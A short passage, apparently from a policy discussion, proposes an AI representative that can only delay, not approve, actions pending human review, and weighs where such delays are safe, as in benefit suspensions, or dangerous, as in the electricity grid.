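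An AI representative would be easier to justify if it could delay actions but not approve them. When it predicted that the people affected would object, it could hold the action until a person or a standing panel had reviewed it. This would be fairly safe for benefit suspensions, where a needless delay does little harm, but dangerous for the electricity grid, where a two-minute delay could shut down the hospital. People would therefore still have to decide beforehand which actions the representative may delay.
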